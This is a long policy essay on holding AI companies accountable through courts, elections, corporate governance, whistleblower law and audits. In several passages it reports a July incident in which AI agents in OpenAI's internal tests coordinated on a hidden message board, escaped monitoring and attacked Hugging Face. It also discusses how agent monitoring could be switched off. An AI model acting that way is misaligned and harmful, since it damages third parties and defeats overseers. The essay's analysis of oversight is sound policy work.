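Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic manipulates its product when it trains Claude not to do certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but said the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

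*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (The National Law Review, 2026) warns that, under the majority's reading, an ordinary software company could be a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. It adds that some contractors may drop Claude entirely because they can't tell which of their internal systems the ban covers.

The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had kept buying Claude through years of Amodei's public advocacy and stopped only when the contract talks failed. Lin pointed to Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. Katsas's account explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using it for unrelated work. However, that wider boycott was at issue only in the California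 case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

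### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the government is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If every supplier can forbid lawful uses, defence policy depends partly on company boards, and the next company might refuse to help defend an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over how they may use it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, but an officer under missile attack can't wait for that call.

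The best argument for the supplier is that its refusal can restrain a state when the law does not. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, as Forethought fears, a company that won't supply AI for mass surveillance preserves a little of that restraint. The company also withholds only its own product, so the government can still use another. Seventeen former security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

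The democratic argument justifies buying from someone else. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that Lin's ruling also allows this. The argument is a much weaker defence of the boycott. Lin found that Section 3252 did not authorise one, so elected legislators had not given Hegseth the power he claimed.

The argument for letting a supplier refuse the government is weaker when there are fewer suppliers. If only one company had an adequate model, its refusal would bind an elected government, but with several suppliers, one company's refusal does little to restrain the government. Congress could address both problems by setting limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply to every supplier and every administration. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

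### Money in the midterms

Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, were the industry's main tool in the November 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received money from Anthropic and Amodei, although Anthropic stipulated that its own donations could not be used for elections.

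NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Together they spent at least $117 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending, across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First's figure may include spending outside those races.

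The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, based on election filings. In a Bloomberg opinion column, Gautam Mukunda says AI billionaires spent more than $29 million, apparently counting other donors too. Bores lost, but the seat went to another advocate of regulation, Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety.

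In November's competitive races, the network spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". NDTV Profit reports that the network spent more than $4.1 million on Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Stan and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives $4.8 million, which includes spending by closely linked groups.

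Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of influence. A network that backed 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and eight in even contests should expect about 43 wins out of 48 (38.8 + 4) even if its money changed nothing. Leading the Future did back many candidates in safe seats. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, but that count has the opposite flaw because it covers only the closest races.

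Spending on a race for a safe seat can still buy access to the winner. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a group needs fewer allies to block legislation than to pass it. But politicians may still disagree with the groups that support them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulation that its funders opposed.

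Spending can also frighten politicians who are not its targets. Mukunda argues that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. Tallies of wins and losses miss legislators who quietly drop a bill for this reason. But the industry also lost support over the New York race when Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected.

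### Public opinion and pre-emption

In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. The questions differ, so the two polls can't show how fast opinion has moved.

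The exit poll also doesn't show how many people voted because of AI. Democrats won across the country, including in races where AI was a minor issue. Still, a Republican technology lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China in AI had failed with voters. AI's unpopularity gives politicians a reason to resist the industry's money, at least while voters are paying attention.

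Much of that money is spent on the dispute over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them. Leading the Future was still seeking a single set of national rules in November 2026.

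Companies have a fair case for a single national set of rules. Fifty sets are expensive to follow, and a model trained in one state serves customers in all of them. The danger is that Congress might abolish the state rules and put little in their place. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A bill to override state laws normally needs the same 60 votes, and until one passes, those laws stand unless courts strike them down. Democrats will control the House, so the most likely bargain would override state laws in exchange for real federal safeguards.

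### Whether safety rules favour the leaders

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Regulation can favor large developers, because a fixed expense takes a smaller share of their revenue. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.03% of the revenue of a company that earns $30 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. A large developer could support such a rule sincerely and still gain from it. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it backed annual independent audits, which it can easily afford. Some other rules, such as a duty to shut a model down, would be hard for open-weight developers of any size to meet, because they can't recall published copies.

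Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, and state laws such as New York's target the largest ones. The leading companies also disagree about safety rules, which one would not expect if the rules clearly favoured them. Anthropic has funded a group that wants strict rules, while OpenAI's president has funded one that wants light rules. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, since it may expect strict rules to cost it less than they cost its rivals.

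Companies can also gain from having no rules, so Leading the Future's campaign could lead to capture just as easily. The useful test of a rule is whether it would still be worth having if its sponsor gained nothing from it. An audit requirement for only the riskiest models, with auditors the developer can't choose or dismiss, passes this test more easily than a licence that existing developers help to award.

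### The company that ruled an empire

Mukunda thinks AI companies are competing with governments for power, and compares these companies to the British East India Company. Founded in 1600, the East India Company eventually minted coins, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It raised those taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or took its money.

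The East India Company shows that a business can govern millions of people. It is weaker evidence that a business can defy its own government, because its monopoly came from a royal charter that Parliament could refuse to renew. When the Company needed a public loan in 1773, Parliament took the opportunity to regulate it. In 1784 a government board took charge of its political affairs. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and most of its remaining business in 1833. After the uprising of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army.

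Britain therefore recovered control in stages, over 85 years, even though the Company had paid many legislators. It could do this because the Company kept needing things that only the state could grant. AI companies also depend on governments, for permits, power supplies, export licences and the courts that enforce their contracts, and none of them has an army. Hegseth's measures showed how quickly a government can use such dependence. But 85 years may be too long if AI improves as fast as its developers expect.

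The recovery also did little for the people the Company had ruled. Indians had no vote in Parliament before or after 1858, so their rule passed from a company answerable to British shareholders to a government answerable to British voters. People in most countries that now rely on American AI are in a similar position. If the US government takes firmer control of the developers, they will still have no vote on how it uses that control.

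## Accountability inside AI companies

Directors and employees can see what an AI company is doing long before a legislature can, and directors usually have the power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not prevent his return days later.

### Five days in November

In November 2023, a non-profit board of six people controlled OpenAI's business and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

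Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft's chips. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the directors never gave them a detailed reason to risk that money. Once most employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, anyone who stayed could expect to work for a company with few staff left. The board could have kept Altman out only by accepting the loss of most of the company or by winning over the staff beforehand.

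A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued to enforce its mission, arguing that the company had betrayed the public by becoming a for-profit business. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and he lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). Musk owns a competitor, so he had a conflict of interest in acting on the public's behalf. But because of his suit, OpenAI's directors had to testify under oath about how they supervise the company, which they had seldom discussed in public.

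### The Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's structure dates from October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI had first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could resist this because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

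Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't make this power exclusive, so other shareholders may also have it. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, not shareholders' financial interests.

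The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot join the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. This is weaker than a veto, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up its controlling shares, and an attorney general who objected would have three weeks to find legal grounds to stop the board.

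OpenAI calls the result the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter weakened that criticism in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Nobody outside the company knows which models were delayed, or for how long.

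Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, checked OpenAI's compliance with the conditions and found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own, although its members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what resources the Foundation reasonably needs from the corporation, so it could demand staff for the committee. But nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment.

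July's attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the committee's powers. The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, but the agents involved were taking part in an internal test. Not For Private Gain describes what OpenAI's staff knew. In May a team noticed agents from separate tests communicating on an improvised message board. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these events, and a committee that meets to approve finished models would have had no obvious occasion to ask.

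In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods of training chatbots and left OpenAI in 2021. He warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) of a "meaningful risk" that people could soon lose control of AI, and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the committee a second member who is independent of the corporation's board and can question its researchers on technical matters. It also met a condition that the attorneys general had set, six weeks before the deadline.

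California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, before seeing the results. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of "safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Thirteen months earlier, he had accepted OpenAI's internal checks as a reason not to oppose the restructuring.

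### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes the place of OpenAI's Foundation. Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, and would receive advance notice of some important board decisions. The Trust now elects four of seven directors.

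The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, replacing the current ones if necessary. They can't halt a model directly either.

Anthropic's seven founders hold a separate share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says this share carries no right to profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four founders control it if a simple majority decides. The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly an eighth of the company at its listing price.

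Employees receive shares that let them vote only on a limited set of matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, Anthropic's governance rules give formal power to roughly the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. This would protect the company if the trustees misjudged a situation, but founders with staff support could also protect themselves from trustees who were right.

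Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The current membership of the board's safety and risk committee supports his point. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists the members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know how to run large organisations, but neither made his career in AI, so they depend on Anthropic's researchers to explain what the company's tests mean.

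The Trust should gain power as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share disappears and the board divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they slow down shareholders who want to remove a bad board.

### Founders whom no board can dismiss

At Meta, the chief executive chooses the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction f of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote, then

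founder's share of the votes = 10f / (10f + 1 − f) = 10f / (1 + 9f).

Mark Zuckerberg would have half the votes at Meta with one eleventh of its shares, or about 9%. With 13% of the shares, he has about 60% of the votes. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them and return to the job.

Elon Musk kept control of SpaceX, which owns xAI, when the company listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic borrowed ideas from the share structures of both Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

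| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The corporation's board | The Foundation's board, most of whose members sit on both |
| Anthropic | A board of seven | The Trust chooses four, and the founders can decide the other three |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | The board | Musk |

Founder control can help safety. Mark Zuckerberg could postpone a model for a year without fear of dismissal, whereas a chief executive with impatient shareholders might lose his job for it. But nobody at Meta can make Zuckerberg postpone one. Anthropic's founders can restrain one another because none of them has a majority alone, but they may be reluctant to, since they have worked together for years and two of them are siblings.

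### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest listing on record. Outside investors can't outvote the founders or the Trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual requirements. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance.

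Going public gave investors more information, because a listed company must publish regular accounts and can be sued for misleading shareholders. It also made suing directors easier. Delaware lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the listing price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, so only a handful of very large investors could have brought a case before. A pension fund with $2 million in shares can now do so. But courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and people who own no shares can't sue under this rule, even if the company's conduct harms them.

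Anthropic's contracts may restrict its directors more than its new shareholders do. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A year of revenue at the July to September 2026 rate would fall slightly short of that, at $67.8 billion. But the company had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold any shares to the public, so it can afford to hold a model back for months. A board that wanted to stop for several years would probably have to renegotiate with its suppliers, some of which are also shareholders.

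OpenAI filed paperwork for its own listing in June and now expects to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Its Foundation would keep control as long as it kept its special shares. An observer told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if the structure lowered the price investors would pay. The attorneys general would then have leverage, because California's memorandum can end only with both sides' written consent.

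### What employees can do

The directors depend on employees to tell them about problems, and employees can also refuse to do the work, resign, or warn outsiders. Companies have sometimes discouraged employees from warning outsiders. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice in 2024, after journalists exposed it.

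In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". No company had a duty to answer it, so the signatories were critics rather than what Bovens calls a forum. Two months later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators. The letter's influence is hard to judge because the Hugging Face attack also happened in July.

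Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa, writing in The Indian Express, note that some researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning. That made it harder to dismiss him as one disaffected employee, and it suggests Anthropic's staff can criticise the company without leaving. But Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public shouldn't have to rely on employees speaking out. A resignation attracts attention once, and afterwards the person no longer sees what the company is doing.

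California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates on any investigation to whoever made a report, and report to their directors every quarter.

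The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It doesn't cover going to the press. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may also have no specific danger to report. California's general whistleblower law protects other workers, but mainly if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

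Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide, and would protect reports about serious dangers even if the company had broken no law. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and employers could not make them sign away these rights. The bill appears not to have passed either chamber. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

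### If the company needs fewer people

These protections work only if someone inside the company knows what is going on. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's research within 18 months. His own estimate ranges from several months to several years. If AI does more of the work, fewer people would see a dangerous project or need to agree to it.

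Suppose n people know about such a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 87% with 200 people, 18% with 20, and 5% with five. The real drop could be steeper, because a leader who needs only five people can choose the most loyal ones. But the last few researchers would be very hard to replace until AI could do their jobs too, so a refusal by any of them might matter more than it does now.

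Automation would also weaken employees who side with their chief executive. If AI had done most of OpenAI's research in 2023, the staff's threat to leave would have mattered much less. The board might have won if it had kept control of the models and chips.

One reply is that automated research could be easier to supervise than human research. AI agents do much of their work in text that a company can store and another AI can search, whereas people have unrecorded conversations and keep doubts to themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not have reconstructed the conversations of 1,200 employees in that much detail.

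The same incident shows that a record helps little if nobody examines it in time. OpenAI has a system that monitors its agents' written reasoning, but it did not run on those evaluations. Staff who saw the agents' message board in May did not understand its significance, and OpenAI later erased the board by accident while rebuilding the crashed server. The company did not realise that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

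If only managers can read the logs, they can monitor everyone else without being monitored themselves. They could use the system to find an employee who was preparing to report them. It would be better to have OpenAI's safety committee read the logs. The committee lacks staff, but it could use AI to search them, as long as the managers it was checking had not set up the search.

Outside assessors could also read the logs. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols include discussions with employees, who may know things that are not in the logs. A chief executive who wanted to hide a project would probably start by switching off its monitoring, so the assessors need to know which systems OpenAI does not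 monitor and who decided not to monitor them.

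## Accountability to the public through audit, law and inquiry

A company that invites assessors can also limit what they see or send them away. A law can remove that choice by making the company answer to someone it did not choose, who can demand more information and impose penalties. The European Union and several US states have written or proposed such laws. At the federal level, the United States has a non-binding agreement.

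### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits each company to four layers of checks, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator independently checks the same thing. A committee of independent directors receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

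The Accord covers training as well as release, and it mentions models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In this respect it is broader than OpenAI's agreement with California, which has a gap in its coverage of internal tests such as the one behind July's attack on Hugging Face.

But the companies report only to themselves. No public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. US House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for breaking the agreement but did not say what they would be. The agreement's text allows that legislators may later turn the commitments into law.

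According to CNA (2026), each company agreed with officials on 3 December that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice. But their order is odd, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. Auditors hired early could help improve weak standards, but if they help write them, they will later be checking their own work.

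### The instruments compared

The table applies Bovens's elements of accountability to the Accord and to the main laws and bills.

| Instrument | Who must be told | What the company must disclose | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, voluntary | A committee of the company's own board | Findings of the internal team and the outside auditor | The same committee | Repairs; no legal penalty |
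| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office; the public, for a summary of training data | Technical documents on request; for the riskiest models, also serious incidents | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
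| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | A safety framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | A private body approved by the attorney general | Evidence that the developer meets the body's standards | That body | Gain or loss of a certificate that gives some protection against lawsuits |
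| California AB 1405, 2025 text | A state agency that registers AI auditors | Information about the auditor; the audited company gets the audit report | The agency collects complaints about auditors | A complaint on record; no duty on developers to undergo an audit |

The table describes SB 813 and AB 1405 as their sponsors drafted them in 2025. Later amendments may have changed the bills, and neither entry should be read as current law. The table omits Illinois's SB 315, whose final terms and status are unconfirmed.

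The EU has the strongest powers in the table. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and get access to the source code if it needs to. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. It has been able to use these powers, and to fine developers of general-purpose models, since 2 August 2026. The amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring.

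The main gap in the EU rules concerns models that a company has not put on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer that kept its best system for its own researchers could therefore argue that much of the Act did not apply. California's SB 53 goes a little further, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

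The American state laws mostly require disclosure. A developer writes its own safety framework, publishes it, and can then face a lawsuit for departing from it. This lets companies try different methods while nobody yet knows which work best, but it also gives them a reason to promise little. Whether the state laws survive depends partly on the dispute over federal pre-emption.

A forum may also have goals of its own. In October, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) described how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into possible harms from AI. An FTC official then told reporters that the country had to win the race to build it, and Trump threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. Days after the Accord, he put the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on the task force that manages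 relations with the companies Ferguson is investigating. The FTC meets Bovens's definition of a forum, with power to question companies and take them to court, but it might use that power to hold them to account for being too careful.

### How an external audit would work

An auditor checks a claim against evidence and reports the result. For example, an auditor might check a developer's claim that software watches every AI agent the developer connects to the internet and alerts staff within ten minutes if an agent tries to enter a system without permission.

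Under the Accord, the company appoints the auditor, while under the EU Act the Commission can send its own experts. Whoever makes the appointment also influences the audit's scope. Scope matters in this example because an audit limited to models already on sale would miss agents in training.

The auditor needs access to the agents' logs, the settings of the monitoring software, a list of every system that can run agents, and the staff who receive the alerts. The list is the hardest item to check, because a company can leave a system off it by mistake or on purpose. The auditor could compare it with records of which chips were running, since an agent on an unlisted system still uses computing power.

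An audit also needs a standard that two auditors could apply and get the same answer, such as an alert within ten minutes. "Effective monitoring" is too vague to pass or fail. The auditor could stage harmless break-ins and time the response. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

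Sampling alone can't show that monitoring software watches every run. If an auditor picks 300 runs at random and finds that the software watched all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 1% of all runs (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the sample size). That would be reassuring for a company with a thousand runs. But OpenAI had billions to review when it searched its past activity in 2026, and missing 1% of one billion runs would leave ten million unwatched. An auditor therefore also has to test whether anyone could start an agent with the monitoring switched off.

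The audit report should state what the auditor examined, what they left out, what they found and how sure they are. Someone also has to receive the report. A board committee can order repairs quickly and keep security flaws secret while engineers fix them, but it can also file the report and do nothing. A regulator who received the same report could ask six months later what had changed.

### When the audited company pays

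Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses technology companies' security. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the Accord requires independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might accept a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the auditors' work.

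Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. Stricter qualifications would bring her firm business and keep out cheaper competitors, so her preference for accreditation deserves some caution. But the Accord's text supports her criticism of it.

She also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, from accountants and other assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Few firms have both kinds of expertise. The professional body for American accountants and a company called AIUC have started to offer a product that combines a conventional security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents.

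Financial auditing has the same weakness, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 with several protections. Independent directors now hire and supervise a listed company's auditor, the auditor may not sell that company certain other services, and a public board inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Investors can read the auditor's opinion, which appears with the accounts.

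| | Financial audit of a listed US company | Audit under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Who appoints | Independent directors | The company; the text does not say who within it |
| Standard | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Still to come |
| Who sees the opinion | Everyone | The board committee |
| Who checks the auditor | A public board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission | Nobody named |

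These protections come from financial auditing, a much older field. Accountants mostly agree on what counts as revenue, while AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. A detailed standard written today might make companies spend money on the wrong tests for years. But legislators could copy the rules on who appoints the auditor and who reads the report now, because those rules don't depend on how models are tested.

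An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests how much these rules matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, found that the auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants later polluted less.

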